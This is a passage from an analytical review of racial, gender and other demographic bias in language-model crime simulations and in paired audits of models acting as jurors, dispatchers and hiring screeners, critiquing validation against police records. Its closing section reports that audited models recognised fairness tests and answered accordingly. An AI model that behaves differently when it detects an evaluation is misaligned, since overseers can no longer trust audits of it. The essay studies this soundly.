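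The two studies may disagree largely because they asked different questions. People have written much more about women feeling unsafe on empty streets than about whether women find a city scene pleasant. A label should matter most when the training text links it to the subject of the question, and people write a lot about race, gender and crime. If so, simulated offenders are closer to the first study, but neither study tested race.

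The profiles also differed, in that Llava received one attribute at a time and Qwen received four, so income could have displaced gender for Qwen. The Pew results fit this explanation only partly, because the models there tended to keep gender.

The answer format can also hide small effects. Qwen put 77.8% of its ratings at the two ends of the scale, against 35.3% for people, so a persona's slightly gloomier view would often not change its rating. A yes-or-no decision about a crime can also hide a label's effect. If changing the label raises the model's probability of "yes" from 10% to 20%, a simulation that always takes the most likely answer records no crime under either label, while one that samples answers by probability records about twice as many crimes after the change.

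Averages can also hide a label's effects. In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) had 23 models rate texts for politeness, intimacy and offensiveness, with and without a demographic profile. Averaged over all groups, profiles barely changed how well instruction-tuned models, the kind behind chatbots, matched human raters. But profiles moved the models' ratings closer to those of majority groups and further from those of minority groups, and the two shifts nearly cancelled out. A label could also greatly change the rating of a single text. For one comment about men making laws on women's bodies, Llama 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 0% without a profile, 12% when simulating a man and 84% when simulating a woman. Two of the four women who had rated the comment chose that answer.

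*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz et al., 2025) compared ways of giving a model a demographic identity and found fewer stereotypes when the prompt used a name or a mock interview in which the person states their race. Two teams could therefore test the same identity on the same model and report different effects because they worded their prompts differently.

In the street-safety study, personas changed how many scenes the model called unsafe but barely changed the ranking of the 56 cities (the rank correlation was 0.976). If offender labels worked the same way, they would change how much crime a simulation produces more than where it happens. But in that study the same persona judged every city, whereas the racial mix of CrimeMind's offenders varies by neighbourhood, so their labels could also change where crime happens.

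### From answers to offences

Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research*, argue that matching survey answers cannot show that a simulated group will act as the real one does, since people often fail to do what they say. A robbery involves a victim, a possible arrest and perhaps prison, and answering a survey has no such consequences. As far as they know, researchers have checked simulated people's behaviour only against laboratory tasks and economic games. They also cite evidence that simulated respondents share misinformation almost exactly in line with their beliefs, while the link in real people is moderate. By the same logic, a simulated man who approves of theft might steal at every opportunity, even though many real people who share his opinions never steal.

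The closest evidence on decisions comes from simulated everyday situations. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 create 20 personas for each group, with names, backgrounds and personalities, and choose between two actions on their behalf. They collected 506 scenarios in which the choices differed by race, gender identity or politics. For example, female personas were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. Native American and Pacific Islander personas chose formal channels, such as an online booking form, in 39.9% of relevant cases, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian personas.

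These results show that labels can affect a recent model's choices as well as its opinions, but not how often, because the researchers looked for scenarios in which the choice differed by label and rewrote those in which it didn't. Both actions in a scenario also had to be reasonable, so robbery could not be one of them.

A model that shows little bias in survey answers may still make biased decisions. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2025), which introduced the method behind the atlas, found that GPT-4o showed little bias when questioned directly, but its agents' decisions differed more between groups than those of earlier models' agents. Several of these differences were in the same direction as differences in real behaviour, so a gap between simulated groups does not by itself show stereotyping.

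Models' tendency to drop identities is the finding most likely to carry over to simulated offenders. The standard prompt in the Pew study cast the model as an expert demographic researcher, much as CrimeMind casts it as a criminologist. Rennard and Xypolopoulos tried other framings on two models, including one that had the model simulate individual people, and the scores changed by about two points at most. The sizes of the effects do not carry over. A gender label that doubles a shift in opinion could double simulated robberies or leave them unchanged, and finding out would require a test on simulated offenders.

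## Whether matching crime records shows that a simulation is fair

Zeng and colleagues score CrimeMind against police records, and Wang and colleagues compare the crime rates in *Law in Silico* with official ones. Neither team claims that its simulation is fair. But both offer agreement with official figures as evidence of realism, and anyone defending a simulation in which one group commits more crime than another could extend the reasoning:

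1. The simulation reproduces recorded crime.
2. Recorded crime reflects the offences people commit.
3. So the differences between groups in the simulation are realistic.

There is some trouble at every step, and most of it is at the last.

### How closely *Law in Silico* matches official rates

Wang and colleagues simulated four unnamed countries, two rich (A and B) and two developing (C and D), with 10,000 agents in each setting. They sampled most of the agents' attributes, including religion, from statistics for each country. An agent's profile can also describe the country's level of development, social cohesion, gun laws and immigration.

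Each agent faces one scene and picks one of three options. In the theft scene, an agent who craves luxury sees a Hermès bag in a shop window and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. In the assault scene, a stranger in a bar spills beer on the agent and shoves him, and the agent can hit the stranger with a bottle. In the third scene, the agent is abroad and short of money, and a stranger offers cash for sex. The model answers with a single letter and gives no reason.

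Wang and colleagues ran the scenes with two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They had no official rates for the sex trade, which is legal in two of the countries. For theft and assault, the rates per 10,000 people were:

| | Country A | Country B | Country C | Country D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft, official | 135 | 157 | 1 | 4 |
| Theft, Llama | 103 | 159 | 10 | 241 |
| Theft, Qwen | 116 | 179 | 3 | 28 |
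| Assault, official | 26 | 17 | 1 | 3 |
| Assault, Llama | 1,199 | 713 | 3,624 | 4,100 |
| Assault, Qwen | 25 | 22 | 1 | 217 |

Qwen did well in the first three countries, where Wang and colleagues put its largest error at about 20 per 10,000. That is a lenient standard for Country C, where official crime rates are so low that a model that never chose crime would miss them by only 1 per 10,000. Such a model would also be more accurate than Qwen on theft there. In Llama's simulation, 36% of the people in Country C hit a stranger with a bottle.

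The official and simulated figures also measure different things. An official rate counts offences per resident, while the simulated rate is the share of agents who commit a crime when they meet one tempting opportunity. To get from one to the other, you need to know how often such opportunities come up:

offences per person per year = opportunities per year × P(crime | opportunity)

If people faced a temptation like the handbag ten times a year, Qwen's theft rate for Country A would be about 1,160 per 10,000 instead of 116. Wang and colleagues don't estimate the number of opportunities, so the close match in levels is partly due to luck or to the models having seen crime statistics in training.

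The simulated people also react more strongly to the threat of punishment than real people do. When the prompt for Country A warned of serious consequences (one to two years in prison for the theft), no agent committed any of the three crimes.

The version of *Law in Silico* that appeared in July 2026 at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, describes the comparison differently. Wang and colleagues write in its abstract that they "calibrate agent behaviors against real-world crime data". Calibrating a model means adjusting it until its output fits the data. A match with the same data then shows only that the adjustment worked, so developers need other data to test the model.

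### Unrecorded crime or a stereotype

Both models produced far more crime in Country D than the police there record. Wang and colleagues argue that official figures understate crime in developing countries because these countries have large rural populations, few police and low rates of case registration. They therefore do not believe the models failed, and suggest that the simulation may reflect crime the police miss.

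Poor police record-keeping may explain part of the gap. But the police in Country D would have to record just one assault in 72 for Qwen's assault rate to be right, and about one in 1,370 for Llama's. The two models' rates differ by a factor of 19, so at least one is badly wrong however many assaults the police miss. Llama also exceeded the official assault rate 46-fold in Country A, a rich country where poor record-keeping is a much less likely explanation.

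Wang and colleagues also apply this explanation inconsistently. Country C is a developing country too, so by their reasoning its official rates should be too low, and a good simulation should exceed them. Yet they treat Qwen's close match there as a success. If a match counts as evidence of accuracy and an excess as evidence of hidden crime, it is hard to see what result would have counted against the model.

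The rival explanation is that the models stereotype people in Country D. Qwen's figures give this some support. Drug users committed all its assaults in Countries A and D, but 28% of drug users in Country D hit the stranger, compared with 0.9% in Country A. Drug use is rarer in Country D, so its users may be a more unusual group, but that seems unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference.

A victim survey could distinguish between the two explanations. According to official records, people in Country D commit assault about a ninth as often as people in Country A, but in Qwen's simulation they do so about nine times as often. Researchers would ask random samples of people in both countries the same questions about whether anyone had attacked them in the past year, whether or not they told the police. The answers would show which ratio is closer to the truth.

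Comparing types of offence would also help. If missing records explain the excess, it should be largest for the crimes that victims seldom report. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) estimates that police in the United States learn of 47% of assaults but only 25% of thefts other than burglaries and vehicle thefts. Yet Qwen's excess in Country D is larger for assault (72-fold) than for theft (7-fold). Victims in Country D may report crimes differently from Americans, which is another reason to ask them.

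### Two districts with equal crime

Even a perfect match can be misleading. Suppose two districts each have 200 offences a year, and police record 100 in the first and 50 in the second. One simulation copies the records and another copies the truth. Zeng and colleagues would score them partly by Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, which is 0 when they are identical. For distributions P and Q with average M = ½(P + Q),

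JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/mᵢ)

The records put two thirds of crime in the first district, so P = (2/3, 1/3). A simulation that copies them has the same distribution and scores a perfect 0. The true distribution is Q = (1/2, 1/2), which makes M = (7/12, 5/12). Then

KL(P‖M) = 2/3 ln(8/7) + 1/3 ln(4/5) ≈ 0.0146

KL(Q‖M) = 1/2 ln(6/7) + 1/2 ln(6/5) ≈ 0.0141

JSD ≈ ½(0.0146 + 0.0141) ≈ 0.014

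The simulation that reproduces crime accurately therefore scores worse. A penalty of 0.014 is small on a scale that runs to about 0.69, but CrimeMind and the best rule-based model differed by only 0.0064 on this measure in Chicago.

The measure compares shares, not totals, so missed crimes don't affect the score if police miss them at the same rate everywhere. If police had recorded 50 offences in each district, the truthful simulation would also have scored 0. The argument therefore depends on police recording about the same proportion of crime in every neighbourhood, not on complete records.

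Suppose the first district is 90% Black and 10% White, the second is the reverse, and the districts are otherwise alike, with equal numbers of potential offenders. A simulation in which race makes no difference produces equal crime in both districts and scores 0.014. A simulation in which Black offenders commit crimes 2.43 times as often as White ones produces twice as much crime in the first district, because 0.9 × 2.43 + 0.1 is twice 0.1 × 2.43 + 0.9. It scores 0. A developer who chose between language models on this score would pick the one with the racial stereotype, even without looking at race.

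### What American records miss

Comparing the two official measures of crime in the United States can show how uneven the records are. The FBI collects the incidents that police agencies report, while the National Crime Victimization Survey covers nonfatal crimes whether or not anyone told the police (Remrey and Tinney, 2026, *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*).

Nearly all police agencies of any size now take part. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) puts the agencies' coverage at 96% of the population. But this is a measure of how many agencies send in data, and they can send only the offences they know about. Tapp and Coen give the share of crimes that came to police attention, according to victims:

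| Offence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 43% | 41% |
| Vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Other theft | 25% | 25% |

Differences in how often crimes are reported can distort a crime map even if every police officer is fair. If thieves take 200 cars in one district and 200 bicycles in another, police will hear of about 150 thefts in the first and 50 in the second. To score well against all recorded crime, a simulation would have to produce three times as many thefts in the first district as in the second.

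Victims' race seems to matter less. In 2024, police learned of 51% of violent crimes against Black victims and 48% of those against White and Hispanic victims. The figures by income are harder to interpret because the order reversed between years. In 2023, police learned of 39% of violent crimes against people in the poorest households and 54% of those against people in the next income band. In 2024, the figures were 56% and 43%.

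Other offences, such as drug possession, have no victim who might call the police. Officers find most of these themselves, so the records depend heavily on where they patrol and whom they search, and extra patrols can generate extra records.

### Gender and race in victims' accounts

Victims of violence usually see the offender, so their descriptions can be used to check police data without relying on whom the police suspect. In 2024, according to Tapp and Coen, victims described the offenders as male in 76% of violent incidents, female in 19%, and both in 5%. Men also make up about four fifths of the people American police arrest for violent crime. Since most violent offenders are men in both sources, it would be odd to call a simulation biased merely because its men are more violent than its women.

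Victims described the offender as Black in 28% of violent incidents, while Black people were 12% of the population. They described the offender as White in 47% of incidents and as Hispanic in 16%, compared with population shares of 60% and 19%. *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018* (Beck, 2021) reports that 33% of people arrested for nonfatal violent crime in 2018 were Black. The 28% and 33% figures are not far apart, but they can only be compared roughly because they come from different years.

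This is the basis of the best reply to the problem of biased records, which is that a developer could check the simulation against victims' accounts instead of arrests, and much of the racial difference in violent crime would remain. Beck made his comparison to test whether differences in offending could explain differences in arrests. In *BJS Study Refutes Claim of Overall Racial Bias in Arrest Rates* (2021), the Criminal Justice Legal Foundation takes the result as largely refuting the claim of overall racial bias in arrests for violent crime. The foundation campaigns for victims' rights, but it is right that comparing a group's share of arrests with its share of the population ignores any difference in offending.

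The reply is strong for robbery and assault nationwide, because police bias alone could not produce the racial gap in what victims tell survey interviewers. It is weaker when a simulation covers other crimes or individual neighbourhoods.

Tapp and Coen's figures on offenders cover only violence, though their survey found 13.1 million property crimes and 6.7 million violent ones in 2024. Someone whose bicycle is stolen overnight can't describe the thief. The descriptions of violent offenders rely on what victims perceived. The offender's race was unknown in 19% of incidents and the offender's sex in 8%, so the evidence on gender, which is also more lopsided, is more complete than the evidence on race.

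The survey has also become less precise. About 49% of the people selected took part in 2024, the lowest rate ever, compared with nearly 90% in 1993 (Lohr, 2025, *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*). The published margins of error don't account for possible differences between people who refuse and people who answer. The agency that runs the survey also tested a new questionnaire on half the sample in 2024, so the main estimates came from only the other half. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73% in a single year, but victims' habits probably didn't change enough to explain that rise.

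The two official measures sometimes disagree. Asher notes in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey* that the FBI's estimate of vehicle thefts fell by nearly 19% in 2024 while the survey showed little change, even though victims report this crime to police more often than almost any other. Timing may partly explain this, since the survey covers the six months before each interview but counts crimes by the year of the interview.

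For a simulation like CrimeMind, though, the survey's most serious limit is geographic. The half-sample behind the 2024 figures had 109,341 people, or about one for every 2,600 people aged 12 or older in the country. At that rate, a census block group would contain about one respondent at most, on average, so the survey can correct a national total but not a map of crime in Chicago.

Self-report surveys, in which people say what offences they have committed, could cover theft and drug use. Criminologists have run them for decades, mostly with teenagers. They have tended to find smaller racial differences than arrest records do, and a gender gap that is wide for serious violence and narrower for petty offences. But the people who commit the most serious crimes are hard to reach and have good reasons to lie.

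### Matching the total with the wrong people

Even if the records were perfect, a simulation could match them and still be wrong about groups, because neither a national rate nor a crime map shows who committed the crimes.

In *Law in Silico*, for example, Qwen matched the official assault rate in Country A almost exactly, with 25 assaults per 10,000 people against an official 26. But in Wang and colleagues' breakdown by gender, 0.43% of men and no women hit the stranger, which is about 22 assaults. If women committed 19% of such assaults, as they do of violent incidents in the United States, a run would include no assaults by women about 1% of the time. Men may account for a larger share of bar fights than of violence in general. Even so, the simulation appears to have got the total right while leaving out violent women altogether, and it did the same in Country B.

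The gender differences are not consistent either. Wang and colleagues write that men have higher crime rates in all four countries, but in Country D women stole the bag slightly more often than men (0.23% versus 0.20%).

The results by religion are just as mixed. In Countries A and B, people with no religion stole two to three times as often as Christians. In Country D, 2.9% of Muslims, 2.2% of Hindus and 0.5% of Christians committed assault. The gap between Muslims and Hindus could be chance, because there were only about 1,400 Muslim agents. Wang and colleagues concede that the model may overstate the link between some religions and crime. They name theft and prostitution in connection with Islam and Hinduism, but in their figures only 0.7% of Muslims in Country D took the money for sex, compared with 5.4% of Hindus. They also treat similar evidence differently, suspecting a country's police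 when the country had too much simulated crime but considering bias in the model when a religion did.

The result for immigrants is the most informative, because Wang and colleagues ran the simulation both with and without telling the model who was an immigrant. In the main run for Country A, the profiles didn't mention immigrant status, and immigrants stole about as often as everyone else (1.02% and 1.12%). When the profiles did mention it, the immigrants' rate fell to 0.14%, while that of non-immigrants stayed at 1.14%. Among some 1,400 immigrants, that is a drop from about 14 thefts to two. The numbers are small, but this is a rare direct measurement of how a group label changes behavior in a crime simulation.

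Wang and colleagues write that these results agree with real statistics, in which immigrants commit less theft and violence. For theft, however, both runs agree with those statistics. Immigrants' rate was a tenth below that of non-immigrants in one run and seven eighths below in the other, so the comparison doesn't show whether the label improved the simulation or damaged it. Wang and colleagues also report that immigrants took part in the sex trade more often, which was true in Country A (2.4% against 1.6%) but not in Country B, where the two rates were almost equal.

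*Law in Silico* has no race attribute, so none of this can be checked for race. The effect of nationality is also hard to isolate, because the simulated countries differ in income, education and drug use as well as in name.

### Counting the same difference twice

A real difference in crime rates between groups doesn't justify letting the group label in a profile change how the simulated person behaves. Victims' accounts suggest that Black Americans commit violent crimes at a higher rate than White Americans overall. They don't show that a Black man does so more often than a White man with the same income, address and criminal record, which is the comparison that matters when the profile already includes those facts.

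Take an invented city where 4% of poor people and 2% of everyone else commit a crime in a year, whatever their race, and where 40% of Black residents and 20% of White residents are poor. The overall rates are

Black: 0.4 × 4% + 0.6 × 2% = 2.8%

White: 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 2% = 2.4%

Suppose Black residents have a crime rate 1.17 times that of other residents, entirely because of poverty. If a language model raises its answer for the poverty described in the prompt and then raises it again by a factor of 1.17 for the word "Black", it counts the same difference twice, and the simulated gap grows to about 1.4. Either increase alone would match the crime statistics.

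### Segregation as a sign of realism

Zeng and colleagues do offer one piece of evidence about offenders themselves, from a case study of Chicago that measured how far from home simulated offenders committed crimes. Criminologists have found that people tend to offend near home, and CrimeMind's offenders did so more than those in the rule-based models. For one block group, the rule-based models drew offenders from all over the city, while CrimeMind drew them mostly from nearby. Zeng and colleagues conclude that CrimeMind "can better display the segregation phenomenon".

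The first half of this is a reasonable but limited test. They treat a shorter distance as better without comparing it with a measured distance for real offenders in Chicago, so they can't tell whether CrimeMind's offenders stay too close to home. One of the three studies they cite for the benchmark uses offenders' locations "as recorded in police data", and police can record an offender's address only after identifying the offender. If people who offend near home are easier to catch, the distances in such data will be too short.

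Segregation is a worse benchmark. Zeng and colleagues built it into the simulation by drawing residents and offenders from census figures for each block group, so its appearance in the results doesn't come from the language model. The model decides whether an offender commits a crime, and it could shorten the distance between offenders' homes and their crimes in two ways. It might have learned that people know their own streets and find targets there. Or it might choose crime more often when a Black offender is in a Black neighbourhood, which in a segregated city is usually close to where he lives. Both would produce much the same maps, so both would count as realistic in the case study.

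### Validation that fits the claim

Researchers who build other kinds of social simulation also claim more than their tests can support. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 simulations of social behaviour that used language models, all of which predate CrimeMind and *Law in Silico*. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective checks, such as asking people or another language model whether the agents seemed believable.

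By that standard, comparing a simulation's results with crime statistics is better than average. But Larooij and Törnberg also ask that the test match the simulation's purpose and that the results hold up across repeated runs. A hit rate for hotspots is a suitable test for a simulation meant to find hotspots. Drawing conclusions about which people commit crimes requires comparing groups, and Larooij and Törnberg recommend checking whether a model reproduces known disparities without reinforcing harmful stereotypes. Zeng and colleagues give a single figure for each method in each city and don't show how much it varies between runs. In *Law in Silico*, changing the language model moved the simulated assault rate in Country A from 25 to 1,199 per 10,000.

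Larooij and Törnberg raise a further problem with any comparison to published data. Language models are trained on scientific papers and statistics, so a pattern that seems to emerge from the agents' behaviour may already have been in the training data. CrimeMind's prompt names the city, and people have written about Chicago's dangerous neighbourhoods for decades. Some of its success at finding hotspots could be recall, including of any errors in the records and newspapers. Running the same simulation with an invented city name, and with nothing in the prompt that identifies a real neighbourhood, would give some idea of how much of that success is recall.

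## Testing models by changing only race or gender in crime-related cases

A paired test gives a model two cases that are identical except for race or gender and compares the outputs. If the outputs differ consistently, the change of race or gender caused the difference. The tester doesn't need crime records or the right answer to each case to detect this effect.

The best-known early example comes from hiring. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés under either White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Employers called back the applicants with White-sounding names more often. Language models are easier to test than employers because researchers can run the same case thousands of times without one version affecting the response to the next.

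### Signals of race and measures of difference

A tester can state a person's race outright, as CrimeMind's prompt does, or imply it through a name, a dialect or a photograph, and the choice can determine the result. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, pay and legal rights. They signalled the user's race by a label, a first name, African American English or an earlier conversation. In eight of the nine audits, one for each combination of model and topic, at least two signals gave clear racial differences in opposite directions. A single signal gave a different direction from the majority in 32.4% of comparisons for race and 22.6% for gender.

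When the model gives a score, the tester subtracts one average from the other:

Δ = mean score with the cue − mean score without it

Suppose a model rates the urgency of a call from 1 to 5. Without the race or gender cue it always answers 4, and with the cue it answers 3 half the time and 4 the other half. The difference in mean rating is Δ = 3.5 − 4 = −0.5. For verdicts, researchers often report an odds ratio, which is easy to misread as a ratio of conviction rates. If a model convicts 25% of one group and 20% of another, the odds of conviction are 1/3 and 1/4, so the odds ratio is 1.33, although the first group's conviction rate is only 1.25 times the second's.

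Models can also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a gap between groups means little until the tester knows how much the answers vary by chance. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, a test of hiring, lending and medical decisions, describe a mistake in their earlier draft. They had divided the gap between the highest and lowest of six groups by the gap between two runs of the same prompt. The ratio was about 2.4, which they took for a substantial disparity. But the range of six random draws is on average about 2.25 times the gap between two, so they would have got nearly the same ratio if the names had made no difference.

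### Earlier work on dialect and doorbell videos

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, invented trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. Some texts were tweets in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up") and others were in standard American English. In one set, the standard texts were translations of the tweets, so only the dialect differed. The prompts never mentioned race.

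The models convicted 68.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 62.1% of the others. When the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over a life sentence for 27.7% of the defendants who used African American English and 22.8% of the others. Because a tweet about a bad dream is not evidence of a crime, the models could base their decisions only on the wording. Dialect would probably matter less in a trial with fingerprints and witnesses.

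The other early study used real footage and was not a paired test. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) gave three models frames from 928 doorbell-camera videos and asked whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had recorded what each person was doing, and the researchers used regression to separate the influence of behaviour, skin tone, gender and neighbourhood.

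When the video showed no crime, GPT-4 still recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. Darker skin did not raise these rates, but the neighbourhood mattered, even though the prompt did not give the camera's location. Other things equal, GPT-4 was 31 percentage points less likely to recommend the police in an all-White area than in one with no White residents, and Gemini was 16 points less likely. GPT-4 refused to answer about four times in five, so its figure is based on only 257 videos. Gemini's figure is also hard to interpret, because when the video did show a crime, Gemini recommended the police more often in majority-White areas (64.7% against 51.8%).

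Jain and colleagues had expected any bias to involve skin tone, and they warn that auditors may test only for the biases they already have in mind. A paired test has the same weakness, because it can find only the effects of what the tester thought to change.

### Simulated jurors and judges

The models treated White defendants more harshly than Black defendants in the largest of the courtroom tests with a clear result on race. *LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) repeated an experiment in which people had read an eight-page transcript of an invented sexual-assault trial, this time with GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the jurors. The transcript came in 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White), his job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and the delay before the accuser went to the police (5, 20 or 35 years). Each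 model judged each version 32 times, for 2,304 responses in all.

The odds of a guilty verdict were 1.58 times as high for White defendants as for Black defendants. The models convicted in only 21% of cases, so this means they convicted very roughly 24% of White and 18% of Black defendants. The human jurors in the original experiment had leaned the same way. Race had much less influence than the number of accusers, which multiplied the odds of conviction by 18.

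The questions the models answered before giving a verdict may have contributed to their harsher judgments of White defendants, but cannot fully explain them. One of the nine questions asked how worried the models were about appearing racist, which could make any juror more careful with a Black defendant. However, GPT-4o and Claude had already judged White defendants more harshly in a pilot study without those questions. Stereotyping may be another explanation, because the models rated the White defendant as a more typical sex offender, and this accounted for part of the gap. If they were applying a stereotype about one kind of crime, the same models might treat Black defendants more harshly in a robbery trial.

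The result also depended on the model. Race had no significant effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimates of guilt, which hardly varied.

The evidence on theft comes from a small Polish study, *Bias or Justice?* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025). It had three open models pass sentence on a person who hid a smartphone in a jacket and walked out of a shop, using indictments written for the study. One experiment changed the accused's gender and another changed the birthplace, comparing Warsaw with cities in the Middle East and Africa.

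Gender made no significant difference to the length of the prison sentence in any model. The only significant gap was in Llama 3.3's suspended terms, which averaged 23.4 months for men and 20.9 for women (p = 0.012). This was one of six comparisons, and if gender had no effect, about 7% of such sets would still include a result this extreme. Mixtral gave men sentences a third longer than women's, but its sentences for men ranged from zero to 40 months for the same theft, so a gap of that size could easily be chance.

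Birthplace had a clearer effect, and it favoured defendants born abroad. Gemma 2 sentenced women born in Warsaw to 4.5 months on average and women born abroad to 2.4. Llama's suspended terms for men were 23.4 months for those born in Warsaw and 16.6 for those born abroad. Struniawski and colleagues write that the disparities they found "strongly align with patterns documented in legal literature". For ethnicity, however, their results run opposite to the research they cite, which reports harsher sentences for Black and Hispanic defendants.

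### Emergency calls

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the most detailed crime-related test, LLM-DispatchBias. Eleven models read transcripts of invented emergency calls to the police and assigned each a priority from 1 (no officer needed) to 5 (immediate specialist response). The test used 15 scenarios, five each for race, gender and Muslim appearance. Each scenario had two versions, both available in English and Mandarin, and each model judged every version 30 times in each language, for a total of 19,800 decisions.

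The facts of the call mattered most. In the six scenarios that described violence in progress, such as a stabbing in a park, the models gave nearly the same priority whoever was involved. Ignoring direction, the differences averaged 0.015 levels, compared with 0.207 in the nine more ambiguous scenarios. Some of the second figure is noise, because random differences in opposite directions don't cancel out when direction is ignored. Still, all 34 differences of half a level or more came from the ambiguous calls.

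These are the average differences for the ambiguous calls about race and gender, with the direction kept:

| Call | What changed | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle stolen overnight | Suspect described as a Black man | −0.03 | +0.02 |
| Drunk, aggressive man outside a bar | Suspect described as a Black man | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| Caller followed home at night | Suspect described as a Black man | −0.22 | −0.11 |
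| Caller followed home at night | Victim a woman instead of a man | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Neighbour with bruises | Victim a woman instead of a man | +0.09 | +0.20 |
| Underwear stolen from a laundry room | Victim a woman instead of a man | near 0 | +0.17 |

Describing the suspect as Black made the call outside the bar slightly more urgent and the call from the person followed home less urgent. Both effects were statistically significant in English, but neither was in Mandarin. Guey and colleagues note that the second effect contradicts both the stereotype and research on human dispatchers, and suggest that safety training may have overcorrected.

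The comparison version didn't describe the suspect at all, so the test can't separate the effect of "Black" from the effect of mentioning race. A model might have learned from news stories that callers who mention a stranger's race are sometimes reporting someone who has done nothing wrong, and so give their reports less weight. A third version describing the suspect as a White man would show whether this was happening. It is also unclear whom the lower priority favours, because it may spare a Black man an armed response but also leave a frightened caller waiting.

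The gender differences in the table all concern victims. Two scenarios varied the attacker's gender, and the models treated a woman with a knife much like a man with one. But both scenarios involved violent crimes in progress, where hardly any cue made a difference. Whether models find a woman less suspicious than a man in an ambiguous situation is still an open question.

The choice of language mattered as much as the choice of cue. The average racial difference was about twice as large in English as in Mandarin (0.109 against 0.055), while the average gender difference was about twice as large in Mandarin as in English (0.154 against 0.079). Across all scenarios, the average difference was 0.269 levels for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.033 for Llama 4 Maverick. A police force would therefore learn very little about DeepSeek in Mandarin by testing Llama in English.

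### Race stated and race implied

Models convicted people who wrote like Black Americans more often in the dialect trials, but convicted Black defendants less often in the sexual-assault trial, where the transcript stated the defendant's race. The crimes, models and evidence all differed, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. But a single model can also respond more favorably to Black people when the prompt states their race than when only their dialect suggests it. Hofmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 associated African Americans with words like "passionate" and "intelligent" when the prompt named the group. When the prompt only quoted African American English, the top words included "suspicious" and "aggressive".

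The likely reason is training in which developers use human feedback to steer models away from offensive answers. The people giving the feedback are more likely to notice an insult to a named group than a slightly worse opinion of someone who writes "finna". GPT-3.5, which had this training, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3, which did not, but its associations with the dialect were about as negative.

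In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism inside Llama 3, comparing the original model with the version Meta had trained to behave well. When asked directly whether black was associated with guilt, weapons and other negative things, the original model agreed 49.6% of the time and the trained model 8.1%. But when the task was only to match the words "black" and "white" with words like "wallet" and "revolver", the trained model paired "black" with the negative word 91.4% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the original.

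Measurements of the models' internal activity suggest that the trained model was processing "black" and "white" as colours, so whatever restrains it on the subject of race was not triggered. When the researchers replaced that activity in a smaller Llama 3 with activity recorded from a phrase plainly about race, the biased matches fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

This is good evidence that a model has to detect race before its training can restrain it, but weaker evidence of a hidden prejudice against Black people. If the model processed "black" as a colour, it may have matched the word with guilt because darkness is an old symbol of evil. When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced the colours, the trained model made the biased match only 38.5% of the time, which is less than chance.

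Tonneau and colleagues measured how often models identified a user's race when asked. GPT-5.2 identified users as Black 99.3% of the time when it was told they were Black, 9.7% when they used African American English, and between 8.6% and 35.6% when they had Black-sounding names, depending on the list of names. A safeguard that depends on recognising race could therefore miss most implied signals. Dialect changed the advice of OLMo 2, a small open model, more than that of the other two models, even though OLMo 2 never identified a user as Black from dialect.

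A profile in CrimeMind includes both a stated race and an address that implies one. If the same pattern holds there, the word "Black" could have little effect on the model's output while a South Side address still changes it.

### Tests that models recognise

Models may also detect that they are being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The applications in each comparison differed only in the name. After correction for multiple testing, none of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference.

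When the models saw four applications side by side that were identical except for names associated with different races, they gave all four the same rank every time. When asked afterwards what the request was for, they said it was a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time, without being given a hint. They also ranked the four applications equally when only a hobby differed, so the equal ranks show that the models noticed the identical text and are not evidence of how they treat race.

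Vohra and Ravikiran therefore disguised the test. Each request had four applications of different quality, and over many requests every race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position on the list. No single request looked like an audit, but the averages could reveal a racial preference. The researchers found no such preference. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places, which was as large as any racial difference in the rankings.

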